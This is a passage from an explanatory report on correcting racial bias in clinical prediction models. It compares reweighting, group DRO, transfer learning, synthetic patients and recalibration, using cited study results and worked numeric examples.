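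Something close to this could have happened in the eICU experiments. At the hospital with the lowest share of Black patients, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 15. If researchers added 1,000 Black patients from the hospital with the highest share, 98.5% of the Black patients in the training data would come from the second hospital and every White patient from the first. Race was one of the recorded patient characteristics, so a model that received it could have used it almost as a label for the hospital. Tan and colleagues don't examine this possibility, but it may be one reason adding a single group's patients gave unreliable results. Removing race from the inputs might not solve the problem, since a model can also identify the hospital from a scan or a laboratory result.

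Different devices can cause the same confusion within a single research program. All of Us gave free Fitbit activity trackers to participants from under-represented communities, while other participants shared data from trackers they already owned. If the two sets of trackers differ in model or age, an apparent racial difference in sleep or heart rate could come from the equipment. The Michigan biobank would have a similar problem if most of its Black participants gave saliva at home and most of its White participants gave blood before surgery.

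Investigators can separate these explanations by enrolling both groups at each site, with the same equipment and over the same period. Device differences are the easiest to check, because a few dozen volunteers can each use both devices. Checking for differences in diagnosis takes more people. With 200 White patients at hospital Y, a rate of 15% would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so it could barely be distinguished from the 10% at X.

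A single-group study avoids the problem if investigators use it on its own, as they did to build and test breast cancer models for Black women. It also works well when added to data that already include enough people from both groups at the same sites. For a pooled model without such data, a mixed study is safer, but it doesn't need equal numbers from each group. With 1,600 Black and 400 White participants at Y, the random error for Black patients would be only 12% larger than with 2,000 Black participants, and the margin of error for the rate among White patients would be about 3.5 points.

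## Correcting the model: reweighting, transfer learning and recalibration

Developers who can't get more data from a group can change how a model learns from the data they already have, or adjust its predictions after training. These corrections usually cost far less than recruitment. But each corrects only certain kinds of error, and some require doctors to know a patient's race when they use the tool.

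### Giving a small group more weight

Reweighting changes how much each patient counts in the average loss that training minimizes. The usual weight is:

weight = group's target share ÷ group's share of the training data

The target share can be the group's share of future patients, or larger if developers want the group to have more influence. Suppose a training set has 900 people from group A and 100 from group B, and the developers want B to count for half. Each member of B gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5, and each member of A gets 0.5 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.56, so one person in B counts as much as nine in A.

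In the earlier example of two groups with different slopes, these weights would have the same effect as enrolling equal numbers. The added error would fall in B and rise in A until it was the same in both. The weights would make no difference to a model that already fitted each group separately, because improving its fit to one group would not worsen its fit to the other.

That example assumed unlimited data. With real samples, unequal weights also increase random error, which statisticians express as a smaller effective sample size:

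effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights

Here the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 2,778, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000 ÷ 2,778 = 360. An average from the weighted data is about as precise as one from 360 equally weighted people. With a target of 20% for B, the effective sample size would be 900. With a target of 50% but only 10 members in B, it would be about 40.

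Reweighting does not make estimates for B alone more precise, because they still come from 100 people. Were and colleagues list this as a drawback of the method, which adds no new information and can make a model learn chance patterns. Reweighting also gives errors in B's records more influence, so one missed diagnosis in B counts as much as nine in A.

Reweighting can't make up for patients who were never enrolled. If the training data include nobody from B, the formula divides by zero. The problem is less obvious if all 100 members of B are under 50. The weights would then make these younger people count five times as much, but the model would still have no data on older members of B. Weighting by race and age together helps only if the data include some older members. If there were two of them and their target share was 5%, each would get a weight of 25, and the model's predictions for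 older people in B would depend heavily on those two.

Weights based on group share can also favor groups that need less help. In *One Size Fits None*, Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025) predicted deaths in intensive care from an American hospital's records. The data were 71% White patients, 9% Black, 3% Hispanic and 2% Asian. The AUC was 0.97 for Hispanic patients, 0.91 for Asian patients, 0.89 for White patients and 0.86 for Black patients. Giving the five recorded groups equal total weight would multiply each Asian patient's weight by 10 and each Black patient's by only 2.2, although the model was least accurate for Black patients.

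Resampling has almost the same effect as reweighting. A neural network learns from small batches, and resampling draws each batch so that every group supplies the same number of patients. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, write the resampling objective as the unweighted average of the groups' losses, the same objective that equal-share weights produce. In the example of 1,000 people, each member of B would appear about nine times as often as each member of A. Developers can instead discard members of the larger group, as in the postpartum depression study, but this loses information.

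### Training for the worst-served group

With reweighting, developers choose the weights in advance. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, adjusts them during training to reduce the loss of whichever group has the highest. Its objective is:

minimize the largest of the groups' average losses

Suppose developers have two candidate models and a population that is 90% A and 10% B:

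| | Loss in A | Loss in B | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Model 2 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.255 | 0.30 |

Ordinary training selects model 1 because its average loss is lower, whereas group DRO selects model 2. As training proceeds, the program measures each group's loss and gives more weight to groups with high losses.

The method also protects against a change in the mix of patients. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) explains that minimizing the largest group loss is the same as minimizing the average loss under the worst possible mix of groups. At any hospital whose patients resemble these two groups, whatever their proportions, Model 2's average loss can't exceed 0.30, while Model 1's could reach 0.40.

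A high loss doesn't always mean that a model serves a group badly. If B's outcomes vary more for reasons that the inputs don't capture, its loss will stay high however much weight it gets, and A may lose accuracy without any benefit to B. Differences in how common the outcome is cause a similar problem. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that when models predicted deaths in hospital, groups with higher death rates generally had higher losses, even when the model ranked their patients well. It tested versions of group DRO that corrected for this, or that used AUC to decide which group needed more weight.

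Group DRO also protects only the groups that developers list. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) shows mathematically that the method gives no direct control over an unlisted group and can leave that group worse off than ordinary training would. A developer who lists "Asian" as one group therefore has no guarantee for Pacific Islander patients within it. *DuetMoE* (2026), a method for medical images, tries to reduce this risk by also varying the weights of individual patients within each group, up to a set limit, but it still uses only patients already in the data.

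### Comparisons with ordinary training

The most favorable recent medical result for group DRO comes from a study of prostate cancer. Do, Ranganath and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Disparities in Prostate Cancer Survival Prediction Through Fairness‐Aware Machine Learning Models*, used records of 418,968 American men who had surgery to remove the prostate, of whom 78.5% were White, 13.2% Black, 4.5% Hispanic and 1.9% Asian. They trained neural networks to predict how long each man would survive, without using race as an input. They added the whole cohort to group DRO as an extra group to limit the loss of overall accuracy.

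The C-index below measures ranking within each group. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed survival probabilities, so lower is better:

| Group | C-index, ordinary | C-index, group DRO | Calibration error, ordinary | Calibration error, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.690 | 0.688 | 0.429 | 0.439 |
| Black | 0.681 | 0.693 | 0.518 | 0.299 |
| Hispanic | 0.685 | 0.687 | 0.385 | 0.345 |
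| Asian | 0.667 | 0.668 | 0.363 | 0.413 |

Group DRO improved both measures for Black men with little loss for White men, but it worsened calibration for Asian men. Among men the ordinary model rated as high-risk, Black men had significantly worse survival than the others, so the model had underestimated their risk. With group DRO, this difference was no longer significant.

However, the absolute predictions were poor for every group. A calibration error of 0.429 means that predicted survival was off by an average of 43 percentage points. The overall Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted survival and what happened, was 0.287 with either method. Predicting a 50% chance for every man at every date would score better, at about 0.25. The paper describes no separate test set, so the gains need to be confirmed in new patients. The results give some evidence that group DRO can shift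 a model's errors between groups, but less evidence that this model is ready for use.

Pfohl and colleagues published a broader comparison in 2022, with less encouraging results. They predicted deaths, long stays and readmissions among 212,140 patients at Stanford, and deaths in two intensive care databases. For each task, they compared ordinary training with balanced batches, separate models for each group and several forms of group DRO. They repeated the comparison with patients divided by race and ethnicity, by sex and by age.

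Pfohl and colleagues found that, with few exceptions, no method beat ordinary training on all the data. In one exception, balanced batches reduced the calibration error for Black patients in the Stanford model for predicting death from about 0.65 to 0.30 percentage points. The improvement was large in relative terms but small in absolute terms, and with so many comparisons, some results would look like improvements by chance. Group DRO typically did no better than the simpler alternatives and required more tuning. The researchers suggest collecting data from more patients or collecting more informative inputs instead.

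The Stanford models received race as an input, which may help explain why the two studies differ. A flexible model that receives race can already make different predictions for each group, so there is less to correct by giving one group more weight. The prostate models' predictions were a compromise between groups with different survival rates, and group DRO could shift that compromise. Neither study tested this explanation. Do and colleagues also report that an earlier study of survival after prostate surgery tried racially balanced data and separate models, and neither helped the groups for which the original model performed worst.

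Results for skin photographs are mixed too. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, compared ordinary training with more than a dozen other methods on seven image datasets, tuning each method separately. Two of the datasets were collections of skin photographs in which the models looked for malignant lesions. These are the AUCs for the group that each method served worse:

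| Training method | Collection divided by skin type | Collection divided by age |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.884 | 0.847 |
| Resampling | 0.890 | 0.848 |
| Group DRO | 0.901 | 0.840 |
| Random changes to the images | 0.902 | 0.847 |

Group DRO helped in one collection and slightly hurt in the other. In the collection where it helped, 48% of the images showed lighter skin and 52% darker skin, so unequal numbers weren't the problem. Randomly altering the training images, a standard technique that ignores skin type, worked just as well there. Across all seven datasets, Tan and colleagues found that many methods designed to reduce bias didn't reliably beat carefully tuned ordinary training.

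These results look much less positive than those in *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models* (2022), a review in which all eight studies that tried to reduce racial bias reported success. Each study chose its own measure of fairness. A method can easily improve one measure while leaving others unchanged or worse, so comparisons that apply the same measures to every method are more convincing.

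### Balancing the wrong characteristic

Rebalancing data by demographic group can fail when something else in the data causes the accuracy gap. Alloula and colleagues describe an earlier case in which a chest X-ray model was more accurate for one sex, and resampling by sex didn't help. Researchers later found that the model was using chest drains and electrode wires as signs of disease, which were not equally common in men and women. When they balanced the test images for drains and wires, the gap disappeared.

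Alloula and colleagues recreated this situation in four datasets of images and text. In the training data, a misleading clue accompanied the right answer in 95% of one group's examples and 80% of the other's. In the X-rays, the model's task was to find fluid around the lungs, the clue was a pacemaker, and the groups were male and female patients. In the test data, the clue no longer predicted the answer.

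Averaged over the four datasets, models trained the ordinary way were 70.5% accurate for the worse-served group. Using resampling or group DRO to correct for the groups that showed the gap did no better, at 69.4%. Correcting instead for combinations of the clue and the right answer raised that group's accuracy to 77.9% and halved the gap, from 6.4 to 3.2 percentage points.

None of these groups were racial, but the same thing could happen with race. Suppose a hospital scans more of its Black patients on portable machines, and a model has learned to associate those machines with severe illness. Balancing the training data by race would leave that false association in place, but balancing combinations of machine and diagnosis would remove it.

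Resampling and group DRO worked nearly as well when up to 10% of the group labels were wrong. That is encouraging for American health records, where recorded race disagrees with the census for about 8% of patients. But the simulated errors were random, while real errors are concentrated in certain groups and clinics.

### Transfer learning for dementia

In transfer learning between racial groups, developers train a model on the larger group's data, then fine-tune it with small adjustments on the smaller group's data. The final model keeps most of what it learned from the first group unless the second group's data clearly contradict it. This method assumes that the groups share many patterns.

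The earlier two-slope example, with a slope of 0.4 in A and 0.1 in B, shows when this helps. Using A's slope for B adds an error of 0.09, while estimating B's slope from 20 members of B adds about 0.05. Taking the midpoint of the two estimates adds 0.035, because it halves both the mismatch and the random error. With 1,000 members of B, the midpoint would add 0.023 and B's own estimate only 0.001, so developers should rely much less on A.

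*Population-specific dementia risk prediction using deep transfer learning in diverse populations* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applied transfer learning to data from 490,031 people in UK Biobank. Dementia developed in 7,745 White participants but only 133 Black and 152 Asian participants. The researchers sorted 282 possible predictors into 27 categories, such as diet, blood chemistry and mental health. Using data from White participants, they trained a small neural network for each category and another network that set how much each category counted for each person. They then continued training the model on Black participants and, separately, on Asian participants, making smaller adjustments and giving extra weight to people who developed dementia.

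The table gives AUCs for participants whom the researchers had held back from training. UKB-DRP is an existing dementia model that other researchers developed on UK Biobank, whose participants are over 95% White:

| Model | White | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer learning | 0.844 | 0.903 | 0.835 |
| Trained on the group alone | 0.844 | 0.807 | 0.745 |
| UKB-DRP | 0.809 | 0.849 | 0.827 |

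Transfer learning raised the AUC by 0.096 for Black participants and 0.090 for Asian participants, compared with training on each group's data alone. These gains are imprecise because the held-back groups included only about 27 Black and 30 Asian people with dementia. The 95% confidence interval for the AUC of 0.903 is 0.827 to 0.961. Transfer learning also did better when the test was repeated on five different divisions of the data, which makes a chance result less likely.

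The comparison shows that data from White participants helped, but not that the adjustment did. Testing the adjustment would require applying the original White-trained model, unchanged, to Black and Asian participants, which the main results don't include. UKB-DRP is the nearest substitute. Transfer learning beat UKB-DRP by 0.054 for Black participants but only 0.008 for Asian participants. There was also an advantage of 0.035 for White participants, for whom there was no transfer, so much of the advantage may come from a better model rather than the adjustment.

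Black participants who developed dementia were on average 10 years older at the start of the study than those who didn't, compared with a 7-year gap among White participants. Because age is one of the strongest predictors, this larger gap made Black participants easier to rank by risk. The model's high AUC for them therefore doesn't mean that it estimates their risk more accurately than White participants' risk.

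Doctors also wouldn't use the network that achieved these AUCs. Liang and colleagues used it to choose 42 or 43 predictors for each group, then fitted a simpler risk score to that group. The score for Black participants has 43 predictors but was fitted to only 133 cases, about three per predictor, so some of its weights could reflect chance. For example, longer mobile phone use appeared to protect Black participants against dementia, which the researchers treat as a hypothesis to test.

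The researchers then tested a reduced score in All of Us, the American database. They could match only 23 of the predictors, so they refitted the score in UK Biobank using those and applied it to 281,033 White, 86,927 Black and 19,498 Asian participants. In all three groups, people with high scores had substantially more dementia than people with low scores. This suggests the score can separate high from low risk in another country, but the full model remains untested there. The median follow-up of 3.7 years was also too short to check calibration, such as whether about 10% of Black Americans with an estimated 15-year risk of 10% develop dementia in that time.

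Fine-tuning can also adapt a model to one person instead of a racial group. In the glucose study, this halved the small effect of racial mix. The approach doesn't require knowing anyone's race, but the tool needs earlier readings from each patient.

### Synthetic patients

Developers can also add artificial patients to a scarce group, for example by generating them with a diffusion model. During training, a program adds random noise to real records or scans in many small steps, and the model learns to reverse each step. It can then turn pure noise into a plausible new record. If the training data include labels such as race and diagnosis, developers can request, for example, a Black patient who returned to hospital within 30 days. *Fair and robust early readmission risk prediction from electronic health records* uses this kind of generator to predict readmission in four racial groups of people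 with diabetes.

Synthetic records vary more than the exact copies that resampling produces, and a generator can use patterns from larger groups. But all of its information comes from its training data. If only 100 real Black patients are available, 10,000 synthetic ones won't reveal a risk factor that none of the 100 had. Synthetic records can also make results look more certain than they are, because standard formulas would calculate margins of error as if all 10,000 were real people. Were and colleagues warn that badly generated data can widen the gap in accuracy on real patients.

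Developers can alter real scans instead of generating new ones. *Equitable modelling of brain imaging by counterfactual augmentation* does this with brain scans and reports better results for the group a model served worst. Evidence from skin photographs is less consistent. One of the methods Tan and colleagues tested, Mixup, creates artificial examples by blending pairs of images and their labels. It raised the AUC for the worse-served skin type from 0.884 to 0.894 but lowered the AUC for the worse-served age group from 0.847 to 0.823. Mixup blends images from all groups, so these results don't show what images designed for an underrepresented group would achieve.

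Language models are a riskier source of synthetic patients. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models*, asked seven models to write 140,000 patient records covering 20 diseases. They then compared the racial mix for each disease with American figures. These are the percentages of patients recorded as Black for some of the diseases and models:

| Disease | Actual figure | Yi-6B | Yi-34B | Llama 2-13B |
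|---|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 14.7% | 1.1% | 77.2% | 71.8% |
| HIV | 41.7% | 14.8% | 95.6% | 67.6% |
| Sarcoidosis | 33.2% | 11.9% | 88.2% | 53.9% |
| Colon cancer | 15.6% | 0.4% | 18.4% | 1.5% |
| Huntington's disease | 14.0% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.6% |

The larger models often exaggerated real differences. HIV is relatively common among Black Americans, but nearly every patient with HIV that Yi-34B generated was Black. It generated no Black patients with Huntington's disease. The two Yi models also erred in opposite directions for several diseases, so developers couldn't apply one standard correction. The seven models underrepresented Hispanic patients by an average of 12 percentage points.

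Some of the shortfall arose because models left race out of the record, as Yi-6B did in about 22% of its output. The models are also old, and newer ones may do better. Developers could avoid the wrong proportions by specifying each patient's race in the request, but that wouldn't ensure realistic symptoms or test results. Huang and colleagues checked who appeared in the records, not whether a prediction model trained on them would work.

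### Recalibration and group thresholds

Recalibration leaves the trained model alone and converts its predictions into more accurate risks. Developers need a sample of patients from the group whose outcomes they know. A common method fits two numbers, a and b:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Recalibration can fit two numbers, a and b, so that a patient's new log-odds equal a + b × the old log-odds. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Changing a raises or lowers every prediction, while changing b spreads the predictions out or draws them together. Fitting two numbers takes far fewer patients than training a separate model, but it still takes a fair number. With 100 patients and a true risk of 10%, the margin of error for the group's average risk is about 6 percentage points.

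The next table shows two versions of a group of 300 patients. In version 1, the model predicts twice the true risk but ranks patients correctly. In version 2, its predictions have no connection with who falls ill. Recalibration here simply replaces each prediction with the observed rate:

| Original prediction | Patients | Version 1: fell ill | Version 1: new prediction | Version 2: fell ill | Version 2: new prediction |
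|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 5 | 5% | 12 | 12% |
| 20% | 100 | 10 | 10% | 12 | 12% |
| 40% | 100 | 20 | 20% | 12 | 12% |

After recalibration, both versions match the observed rates perfectly. In version 1, the AUC is 0.66 before and after, because the patients stay in the same order. In version 2, the AUC is 0.5 before and after, and every patient is now assigned the group's average risk, which is accurate but doesn't help in deciding whom to treat. Recalibration can't fix this because the original predictions don't distinguish between these patients, which would require better inputs or a better model.

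Recalibrating one group can still change how its members rank against people in other groups. If the model's risks for another group were already right, a patient in version 1 originally predicted to have a 20% risk would move from above to below a patient in that other group with a 15% risk. The overall AUC could therefore improve even though no group's own AUC does. A single adjustment for all patients can fail a minority for the same reason, and may have done so in the experiments that combined recalibration with data from other hospitals.

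Group thresholds change the predicted risk at which a tool flags a patient. Suppose doctors want to treat everyone whose true risk is at least 20%. In version 1, applying that cutoff to the original predictions would flag 200 patients, half of whom have a true risk of only 10%. Raising the group's cutoff to 40% would flag only the 100 patients who should be treated. Recalibrating the predictions and keeping the 20% cutoff would flag the same people.

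Hospitals might also use thresholds to equalize sensitivity. In version 1, the higher cutoff finds 20 of the 35 patients who fall ill, or 57%, while the lower one finds 30, or 86%. If sensitivity in another group were 86%, a hospital could match it by returning to the lower cutoff. Doctors would then treat people in this group at a true risk of 10%, but perhaps not people with the same risk in the other group. That may be justified if this group has suffered from missed diagnoses, but it is a decision about priorities and doesn't make the predictions more accurate.

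No threshold would make version 2 better than choosing patients at random. If it flags a third of the patients, it finds a third of those who fall ill. In a real example from the skin photograph benchmark, a tool called OxonFair, which adjusts a model's decisions after training, made error rates for lighter and darker skin almost equal, but the AUC for the worse-served skin type stayed at 0.884.

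### Matching the method to the error

All of these methods need racial labels while developers are correcting the model for racial groups, but only some need a patient's race afterwards:

| Method | Error it can reduce | Is race needed when the tool is used? |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting or resampling | A pooled model's compromise favors the larger group | No, unless race is already an input |
| Group DRO | The same, if the group with the highest loss could be served better | No, unless race is already an input |
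| Transfer learning | A group has too few patients, but shares patterns with a larger group | Yes, if each group has its own version |
| Synthetic patients | The same, if the artificial records are realistic | No, unless race is already an input |
| Recalibration by group | Risks are too high, too low or too spread out | Yes |
| Group thresholds | The common cutoff flags the wrong people in one group | Yes |

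No method in the table repairs label bias, because each one treats the recorded outcomes as correct. If doctors miss diagnoses more often in Black patients, recalibrating to the records would lower those patients' predicted risks and make the problem worse. Developers need better outcome data, or a method that estimates the missing diagnoses, like the one for sepsis described earlier. The methods in the table also don't remove noise, which requires more informative inputs.

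Do and colleagues point out that adjustments made after training need a patient's race when the tool is used, and this information may not be available. A clinic that uses group-specific recalibration must decide what to do for patients whose race is missing and for those who belong to more than one group. The simplest choice is to use a version calibrated on everyone, but those patients get the average correction that group-specific recalibration was meant to replace.
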